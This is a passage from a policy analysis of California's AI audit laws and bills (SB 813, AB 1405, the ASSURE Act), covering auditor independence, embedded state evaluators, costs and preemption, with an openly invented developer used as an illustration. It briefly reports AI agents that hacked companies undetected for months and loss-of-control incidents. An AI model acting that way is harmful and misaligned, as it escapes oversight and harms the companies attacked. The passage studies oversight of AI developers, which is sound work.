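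The shortage exception sensibly addresses the fear that a mandate would halt every release until an auditing profession exists, but it is easy to abuse. A company could advertise for four weeks on terms that no serious evaluator would accept, then report that none had come forward. A stricter version might require the company to tell the regulator who applied, what access it offered them, and why it turned them down.

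There is little evidence on how well the Code has worked. The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies until August 2026. Signatories send detailed reports on each model to the EU's AI Office but have to publish summaries only in some cases, so outsiders can't tell how often companies have used the exceptions. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field four months after the duties began, participation was still concentrated among a few developers, and most evaluators still had no more access than a customer. The larger changes came in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI linked their new arrangements to a White House accord in which companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

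The Code also leaves out the audit that California considered. It requires outsiders to test models but has the company itself assess whether it has followed its own safety framework. If Brackwater had been European, it might have had to let outside biologists test its model, but no independent auditor would have had to check whether managers waited for the results.

### Should a mandate wait for the profession?

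The case for waiting is that a bad audit can be worse than none. If the law requires a report before anyone knows how to write a good one, companies will buy the cheapest report that satisfies the law, and the public will mistake it for proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues support auditing but list this kind of box-ticking among their most urgent worries. The history of accounting offers some support for waiting, since New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, almost four decades before federal securities law required independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public.

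The Assembly privacy committee's staff made the opposing case in 2025, arguing that firms won't train auditors whom nobody has to hire. Brundage and colleagues add that voluntary audits put careful companies at a competitive disadvantage, because they pay for audits while careless companies make the same claims for free.

The history in their paper does not clearly favour either side. The example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, shows that companies will pay for certification without a mandate if buyers avoid products that lack it. American aviation leaders championed the 1926 law that introduced some certification, because they thought aircraft would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

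AI auditing in 2026 has most resembled the last of these, except that no deaths were involved. California had no audit mandate, yet evaluators raised large sums and entered the two leading companies within months of a frightening attack. This is evidence against the claim that only a mandate can create demand. In July, Illinois passed the first audit mandate in any US state, according to MLex (2026), with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. That mandate may have encouraged some of the investment, but the companies made their promises after the attack.

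Under voluntary arrangements, auditors have worked on subjects and for periods that the companies agreed to, and a company can end the arrangement. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that he welcomed the companies' efforts but that they were "only based on their goodwill". A mandate is therefore needed more to make companies give auditors access than to create auditors.

SB 1047's start date of January 2026 was too early because neither the state's audit rules nor the scientific methods for judging whether a model posed an unreasonable risk would have been ready. If Newsom had signed the bill in September 2024, firms would have had 15 months to prepare, and they might have found 21 people in that time. In their first reports, auditors would probably have been reliable on dates and documents but avoided firm judgments about risk. Those reports could still have been useful if readers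 understood which parts to trust.

The 2030 date in SB 53, by contrast, was too late. Its audit was much easier than SB 1047's, and the estimate above suggests that existing staff could do it now. A cautious date was reasonable in July 2025, because the committee could not have known how quickly the field would grow. But the delay alone would have achieved little, because the clause did not assign anyone to write standards.

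California therefore set the earliest start date for its hardest audit and the latest for its easiest. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 matched the timing to the difficulty better, with audits starting in 2028 and a state office accrediting auditors beforehand. Under that draft's certificate rule, a shortage of auditors would have stopped launches, but an exception like the European one would have solved that problem.

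## What did California's 2026 laws on AI auditors set up?

The two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate the people who check AI systems. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, directs GovOps to approve expert assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their work. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an IVO or an auditor.

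### Do the laws require audits?

Some news reports gave the impression that the laws require audits. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is wrong on this point. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements", which is true only in that auditors will have to meet new requirements.

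SB 813 explicitly rules out an audit mandate. Under its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company can build, release and run AI systems in California without hiring an IVO or having anyone audit its compliance. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 has no such disclaimer, but the final version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) places every duty on auditors or state bodies, so it doesn't require AI companies to get audits either.

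Other laws can still require audits. Illinois's 2026 law requires annual audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop. California's Legislature also passed SB 1119, which includes independent audits of companion chatbots for children and teenagers, but those audits concern young users' safety, not catastrophic risk.

### How an organisation becomes an IVO

An applicant must show GovOps its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. GovOps must write the approval criteria, and at a minimum it must consider whether the applicant:

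- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the companies it assesses.

An IVO may take payment from a company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The IVO could still depend on the company in subtler ways. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI paid for the tokens (the units in which developers charge for the use of their models) that METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which were worth about $400,000.

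An IVO assesses an AI system's risks, a broader task than checking whether a company obeyed the law. SB 813 does not list the risks to examine or define how much risk is acceptable. IVOs do not have to audit compliance, so a research group that only tests models could apply.

Each IVO must send GovOps and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its approval. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods, and disclose any changes to its application or to governance or funding that bear on its independence. It need not include the IVO's findings about any company. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must justify the redactions in any published version and keep the full text for five years.

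GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's approval. These procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. SB 813 sets no fines. Losing approval would not by itself stop an organisation from testing AI models, because testing does not require approval.

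Suppose Brackwater, the invented developer, commissions an audit and someone later sues it over harm its model caused. Under SB 813, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", but only if the auditor, whether or not it is an IVO, followed a standard identified under the law. Brackwater could cite the audit as a sign of care, while the injured person might point to a finding that the biologists had tested the model late. A court would probably have considered such evidence anyway, so the clause may change little. Under SB 813, failing to meet one of these standards also does not create liability on its own.

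### The register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition is not limited to frontier models, so it could include an audit of hiring software. An earlier version was narrower. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes minimum standards for AI auditing "pursuant to any state statutes".

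A check on whether Brackwater followed its safety framework would probably count as a covered audit, because SB 53 makes the framework binding. A test of whether Brackwater's model can help a novice make a weapon probably would not, since it examines the model and not the company's controls. Much of METR's and Apollo Research's work may therefore fall outside AB 1405.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The Legislature probably did not intend this ban to cover a company's internal auditors, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works "on behalf of a third party". Read literally, though, the ban could apply to them, and GovOps could clarify this by regulation.

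To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws it audits under, a short description of its services, and an account of its procedures and the standards it applies. The law does not require auditors to pass an exam or hold a licence. GovOps will publish the information on a website, which must include a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors listed.

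Auditors will pay annual fees, which cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. GovOps put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If the final scheme cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors split the full cost, each would pay $50,000. An accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to. The fee would be much lower if thousands of auditors from other fields registered or if the state paid part of the cost.

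### Rules for the audit and the auditor

A registered auditor must give the company a signed report that states the scope and results of the audit, suggests remedies where appropriate, and assesses whether the company followed any internal safety protocols within that scope. The report must also describe material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, which stops an auditor from presenting a review of a few selected files as a full examination.

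However, the auditor does not have to send the report to the state, and the company does not have to publish it. If an auditor found that Brackwater had skipped a promised test, Brackwater could withhold the report. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years, so the Attorney General might obtain them in a later investigation. That could discourage a company from commissioning a voluntary audit if it suspects the result will be bad.

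AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed. An auditor may not:

- take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the company;
- assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
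- let an individual seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit.

Normal payment for the audit does not count as a prohibited interest. The team members must also have, between them, the skills needed for the particular audit.

Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could start negotiating for a job there within days of signing off the audit. The earlier drafts also restricted the disclosure of confidential information, but the final text leaves confidentiality mainly to contracts and professional rules.

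AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they comply with their profession's standards and cover the subjects the law requires. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicating rules that are already strict, but an accountancy licence is not evidence that someone can judge an AI developer's test records.

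An auditor may not stop its employees from telling the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or GovOps that it is breaking AB 1405, or punish them for it. This would protect an employee who reported that a manager had deleted a finding to please Brackwater, but an employee who reported Brackwater's own violation of SB 53 would have to rely on other law. Neither of the 2026 laws restores the safeguard for outside evaluators that lawmakers cut from SB 53.

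GovOps may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. From 2029, removal would bar an auditor from this work, a serious penalty for a specialist firm even without a fine.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield and its commission

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a certification scheme for AI models. Under the original bill, the Attorney General would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. These organizations would have set safety standards and certified models. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits.

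The presumption would have given companies a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme. It would also have made it harder for an injured person to win a lawsuit against a developer certified by a private body, even if that body had missed the danger. The final clause on lawsuits avoids this problem but gives developers much less in return for an audit.

By January 2026, SB 813 proposed a state commission on AI standards within GovOps, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By June, the bill placed the commission in a different agency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a 1 July hearing, describes a seven-member commission that would have written two levels of standards. The lower level would have covered compliance with state law, and the higher level would have recognised systems that substantially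 exceeded it. IVOs would have assessed systems against the higher level.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and finance. It also thought the bill did not make clear whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in effect, rules. TechNet, another trade group, warned of conflicting state standards, pointing to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

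The final law has no commission or tiers. GovOps must instead consider existing standards, consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and align its criteria with other audit rules where practicable. The trade groups' objections probably influenced these changes, which address them closely. The changes also removed the commission, the feature some supporters valued most. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had praised the bill for creating a standing body to keep safety standards up to date.

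### Who supported and opposed the laws

The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both bills, and several child-safety and privacy groups supported SB 813. The Senate approved the earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and the final version by 37 to 0.

Anthropic endorsed the bills in August, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. In OpenAI's announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, with consistent national rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He said a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to endorse some California bills it had not backed before.

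The laws required nothing of the two companies, so they were easy to support. But a wish to avoid audits does not explain that support well, because the companies had also supported Illinois's audit mandate, and in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies in many industries, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The group had opposed AB 1405 since at least August 2025. AB 1405 also regulates audits of ordinary business software, so the group's members have a different stake from frontier developers.

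The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a professional framework for auditors, which was a reason to regulate auditors first. They listed several California bills that had contained an audit requirement at some stage, none of which had become law with it intact. They also quoted a letter in which trade groups said that auditors needed credentials, professional standards and consequences for misconduct. Staff may have taken the trade groups too much at their word, since the groups wrote the letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill that would supply part of that framework. Still, opponents of a future mandate will find it harder to argue that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that the laws were a first step towards audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI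 audit".

### The deadlines

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom used the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to move up some of the work and ask for recommendations on mandatory audits.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| GovOps publishes the requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| GovOps opens the auditor register, sets fees and starts taking misconduct reports | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
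| Only registered auditors may conduct covered AI audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Even if GovOps meets the earlier dates, registration will remain voluntary for 13 months, because the order does not change the date the ban starts by statute. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so GovOps will have only four months after that to finish the IVO criteria. The order gives outsiders no right to enforce its deadlines in court. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and his successor could relax the order's deadlines, though only the Legislature could change the dates in the statutes.

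### How far do the laws repair SB 1047's audit clause?

SB 1047 would have required annual audits without defining who could perform them or what made an auditor independent. The 2026 laws fill many of those gaps.

| Gap in SB 1047's clause | What the 2026 laws add | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No qualifications for auditors | Audit teams must have the necessary skills; GovOps vets IVOs | GovOps does not test competence before registration |
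| No detailed rules on conflicts of interest | Bans on self-review and impairing interests; a 12-month wait for some former staff | Auditors may join the company after the audit |
| The developer chooses and pays | An IVO's fee may not depend on its findings | The developer can still replace a critical auditor |
| Undefined "best practices" | Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist | Few such standards exist for frontier AI |
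| State rules due up to a year after audits began | Criteria and register come before any general audit duty | No date for such a duty |

The independence rules are the clearest improvement. In our invented first year of audits under SB 1047, Brackwater hired a firm that had sold it security advice the year before. Under AB 1405, that firm could not audit any security controls it had materially designed. It might still be allowed to check the biology tests, unless its business ties to Brackwater were close enough to impair its judgement.

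The laws do less to improve auditors' qualifications. GovOps will examine the expertise of IVOs, but ordinary registered auditors mostly describe their own expertise. GovOps could add professional standards by regulation. In 2024, Anthropic worried that the agency might use its rules for auditors to influence developers' safety plans, and AB 1405 gives GovOps a similar power. That power is weaker for now because developers that dislike the rules can decline to have an audit.

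SB 1047 would have given auditors unredacted materials and made their reports public with limited redactions. Under the 2026 laws, by contrast, an auditor can see only what the company agrees to show. If the company refuses to share its test logs, the auditor's remedy is to mention the refusal in a report that only the company has to receive.

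## Would the ASSURE Act bring the audit mandate back?

The ASSURE Act (AB 1) would mostly bring the audit mandate back if it becomes law. It would require the largest developers to undergo outside scrutiny, and the state would assign the evaluators, which neither SB 1047 nor the audit clause that lawmakers cut from SB 53 provided for. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, and the Legislature has not voted on it. It is unclear whether the evaluators would audit compliance or mainly test models and monitor how the company handles risk.

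### What Newsom asked for in September

Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave GovOps until 16 November to advise him on changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consult OES and national experts, and consider whether each change was technically feasible and likely to work. Two of the four changes listed in the order amount to audit requirements.

Under one of them, every large frontier developer would host IVOs "onsite in their labs to conduct periodic audits and evaluations". The IVOs would thus examine the company's conduct as well as test its models. "Periodic" suggests that they would report at intervals, even if they were onsite all year.

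The other would require independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. This is broader than the audit clause cut from SB 53, which covered only a developer's own protocol. A verifier with the test logs could also challenge a misleading transparency report, such as one the invented developer Brackwater might have published after skipping a test.

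Under the proposal, however, an IVO would decide whether the standards for this verification were adequate, so a lenient IVO could approve an easy standard and then pass a company for meeting it. If developers could choose their IVO, some would choose a lenient one.

The order's last two proposals were a "kill switch" for frontier models, which IVOs would check regularly, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. Three of Newsom's four proposals relied on IVOs, but GovOps had not yet approved any IVOs.

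Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. His later order cited apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also noted that some industry leaders wanted stricter regulation. Kuang reported that Newsom had suggested a special legislative session on the subject.

### What GovOps recommended

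Newsom released GovOps's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

- the state should set baseline safety standards, and companies should undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment;
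- companies should report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The shutdown power attracted the most attention and made the headline of LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The first recommendation matters more for audits because it corrects the weakness in the order. The state would write minimum standards, and independent bodies would check whether companies met them. This also answers part of Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 complaint that auditors would have no agreed standards to work from, although the state would still have to write them.

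The announcement's phrase "all AI companies" suggests that the standards would apply to even the smallest start-up. The auditing think tank AVERI described a narrower scheme in its response to the report. It agreed with GovOps that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to classify a company as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. AVERI also agreed that IVOs should prioritize monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement. That is a very different job from checking whether a company published its framework on time, and people have much less experience doing it.

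### Is mandatory oversight feasible?

GovOps concluded that it is. Its secretary, Nick Maduros, said the state did not have to choose between safety and innovation. The report's division of labour makes the task more manageable because the state would set standards and let specialists do the checking, without having to hire all of them itself.

Supporters thought the report was practical. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, Andrew Freedman of Fathom called it a detailed roadmap for quickly setting up independent oversight, though he expected disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also praised the report, and found it encouraging that it left the Legislature to decide who pays and selects the IVOs. This is also a large gap, because an IVO's independence depends heavily on both decisions.

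Newsom's office chose these reactions, so they do not show how widely people support the report. Some of the people quoted also had a stake in it. Fathom sponsored the law that created IVOs, and AVERI exists to promote auditing.

The voluntary arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in the autumn are better evidence of feasibility, because they suggest that developers can keep operating with outsiders on site. But both companies had agreed to those outsiders, and OpenAI had limited what they could study, so the arrangements are weaker evidence of how things would go with a team that a developer has to admit.

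### What AB 1 would change

AB 1 would amend SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. It would also change which companies the law covers:

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

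The computing figure, taken from the bill commentary *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), matches the European Union's threshold. The spending test closes a gap in SB 53. Under that law, a company could spend billions of investors' dollars on training and escape the heaviest duties because it had nothing to sell yet. The test also lets smaller companies avoid those duties if they cross the lower computing threshold without spending much.

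AB 1's central audit provision, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan summarizes it, "mandates independent oversight of large frontier developers through state-assigned embedded evaluators". Her summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see, whom they would report to or when they would start. Lawmakers can amend any of these terms before a vote.

AB 1 would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before releasing it or using it internally. SB 53 imposes this duty only indirectly. With a direct duty, an evaluator could simply check whether the assessment came before the first use. Brackwater would have failed that check in its imagined first audit year.

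Developers would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan intends the new definition of an incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

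### Three versions of the outside examiner

The table compares the evaluator in AB 1 with the auditors in the final text of SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53. The AB 1 column follows Bauer-Kahan's summary.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the examiner | The developer | The developer | The state |
| Who pays | The developer, by implication | The developer, by implication | Not in the summary |
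| How often | Every year from 2026 | At least every year from 2030 | While embedded in the company; no start date in the summary |
| What the examiner checks | Compliance with the bill's main safety duties, and internal controls | Whether the developer followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear | "Independent oversight"; the summary lists no specific tasks |
| Against which standard | The bill's duties, including "reasonable care" | The developer's own protocol | Not in the summary; GovOps had recommended minimum standards set by the state |
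| Who sees the result | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General in full on request | The Attorney General, as a high-level summary; the public, as combined anonymous information | Not in the summary |

The change in who selects the examiner is important, because a developer could no longer replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

The last row could matter just as much. Suppose an evaluator at Brackwater sees managers preparing to release a model that the biologists have not finished testing. Reporting this to OES would let the state ask questions before the release, while reporting it only to Brackwater's management would tell the managers what they already know. Even with a report, OES might not be able to use an emergency order, because a skipped test is not obviously a critical safety incident.

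The developer's payment matters less once the developer no longer chooses its evaluators. A company that pays the state a fixed fee and has no say over who evaluates it can do little to influence the findings through its payment. But if the company negotiates the fee directly with its evaluators, it could still put financial pressure on a team it disliked.

AB 1 would fully restore the audit mandate only if evaluators had to determine whether the company had complied with the law and its own framework. "Oversight" could include that, but it could also mean studying models for dangerous behaviour without reviewing records of how the company approved a release.

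### Should evaluators work inside the companies?

The main argument for state-assigned evaluators is independence. An evaluator sent by the state could give Brackwater an unwelcome finding and still keep working there. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra argued more broadly that the companies "do not get to grade their own safety", and promised to put independent verification into law.

Having the state assign evaluators creates its own pressures, however. A governor worried about AI companies leaving California might prefer undemanding evaluators. Companies, meanwhile, may fear that evaluators will gather evidence for lawsuits. Attorney General Rob Bonta, one of AB 1's sponsors, is suing OpenAI. If employees think that anything they tell an evaluator will reach his office, they will say less. Some of this reticence is unavoidable if the findings are to have any force, but lawmakers could at least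 specify which findings evaluators must pass on.

Another advantage of on-site auditors is that they are present continuously. An annual auditor might have arrived at OpenAI in November, months after the attack on Hugging Face. Someone on site with access to the monitoring records might have raised the alarm in the spring, although OpenAI's own staff were there every day and did not prevent the attack.

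Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also start to see things as the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and has traditionally rotated them to new sites after some years for this reason. California could do the same, but because there are so few large developers, it would be rotating people among direct competitors.

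That makes secrecy harder. Working on site improves security because Brackwater's unredacted test results can stay on its own machines, but an evaluator who moves to a rival the next year will still know what Brackwater was building. Strict confidentiality rules would reduce this risk but could also leave the public knowing very little.

### What it might cost

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's project at OpenAI each had six people. If the state placed six evaluators at each of eight large developers all year, it would need about 64 people (8 × 6 × 12 ÷ 9), assuming each works nine months a year, as the earlier estimate of audit staff did. That estimate put the supply at about 60 people.

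The number of available evaluators would nearly match the number needed, but only if all of them worked exclusively for the state. AB 1's new thresholds may also cover more than eight companies. California could start with smaller teams, or with the two or three developers whose models are most capable.

At AVERI's budgeted cost of about $39,000 per person-month, six people for a year would cost roughly $2.8 million per developer. That is three times the estimate for an annual compliance audit, but less than 3% of the $100 million in research spending that would make a company a large developer, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's spending. Cost is therefore a weak objection to embedding, at least for companies of that size, though finding the people would be harder than paying them.

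### Who supports the bill?

AB 1 has stronger backing than SB 1047 had at the same stage. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, according to Mowshowitz. The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode sponsor the bill along with Bonta, who rarely sponsors legislation. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, had praised the GovOps report for recommending embedded evaluators.

Several people who work for AI developers welcomed the bill in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported it based on what he had heard, and that his colleague Leo Gao was very excited about it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it urgent and said he hoped Google would support it.

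OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the audit mandate in Illinois and have already given some evaluators access. They may still dislike AB 1, because a voluntary arrangement lets a company choose who evaluates it.

Trade groups objected to the 2026 auditor laws because they were concerned about conflicting state standards and considered a Californian audit regime premature. These objections are stronger against a compulsory scheme than a voluntary one. But AB 1 covers only frontier developers, so most companies that sell ordinary business software would have no reason to fear it.

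Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, though he expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems. He also rejects the common complaint that rules for frontier developers amount to regulatory capture because they protect the leading companies from competition. He thinks the bill would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worse off, since its real restrictions fall on them. That seems right for the requirement to host evaluators, which would not apply to a smaller rival that spends less than $100 million a year on frontier research.

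### A companion bill with something easier to audit

On the same day, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit how much computing power developers can devote to recursive self-improvement. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, developers would have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide computing resources between safety research and advancing their models, and independent evaluators would verify these accounts.

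This would be a more familiar kind of audit. An examiner can compare a reported share of computing power with the machines' records, much as an accountant compares a reported expense with the invoices. Companies would still argue about which projects count as safety research, but that question is narrower than what counts as "reasonable care".

SB 27 is also more contentious. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, said AB 1 seemed good but expressed mixed feelings about SB 27, partly because it limits shares of computing power. If lawmakers treated the two bills as a package, opposition to those limits could endanger AB 1's provisions on evaluators. Keeping the bills separate lets the Legislature pass AB 1 alone.

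### Could federal law override AB 1?

Congress could override AB 1, but it doesn't look close to doing so. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Lawyers call both preemption. On 8 December, White described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise on AI safety rules.

The more serious, longer-term risk is that a federal law modelled on SB 53's disclosure rules might eliminate AB 1's evaluators without replacing them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes that the federal government has said it wants to replace the patchwork of state laws with a national framework. It suggests that the more modest state laws, which mirror what companies already do, could serve as a blueprint.

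Much would depend on whether Congress set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. A floor would hold every state to a federal minimum but let California keep its evaluators as an additional requirement, while a ceiling would bar California from requiring more than Congress did. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress and President Trump either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a floor. Trump seems unlikely to do either, since he wants faster AI development and has described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

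OpenAI also wants a national standard, but has encouraged states to act first. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) uses the term "reverse federalism" for states agreeing on safeguards while Washington works towards a national rule. Lehane wrote it in July, before the Hugging Face attack and long before AB 1. The approach works best when states pass similar laws. With state-assigned evaluators, California's requirements would go well beyond those of New York, which requires no annual audit, and companies could cite the difference as a reason for Congress to step in.

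The White House accord on outside evaluators is not an obstacle in itself, because a voluntary pledge doesn't displace a state statute. Some members of Congress are also working on legislation. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a proposal on 19 November, but it is still an outline, at an even earlier stage than AB 1.

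### What happens next

AB 1 was one of more than a dozen AI bills that California legislators introduced on the first day of their new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The session's regular work begins on 4 January 2027. Under California's constitution, committees must normally wait 30 days before hearing a new bill, so AB 1's first hearing is unlikely before the second week of January. Both houses would then have to pass the bill, and they have until 2028 to do so.

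Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, would decide whether to sign the bill. He has promised to move quickly on robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. He made that promise before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, and it does not commit him to embedded evaluators or to any particular way of choosing them.

A bill signed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, although lawmakers could bring that date forward with a two-thirds vote, or set a later start date for the evaluators. SB 1047's June 2024 draft had set the same date for its first audits.
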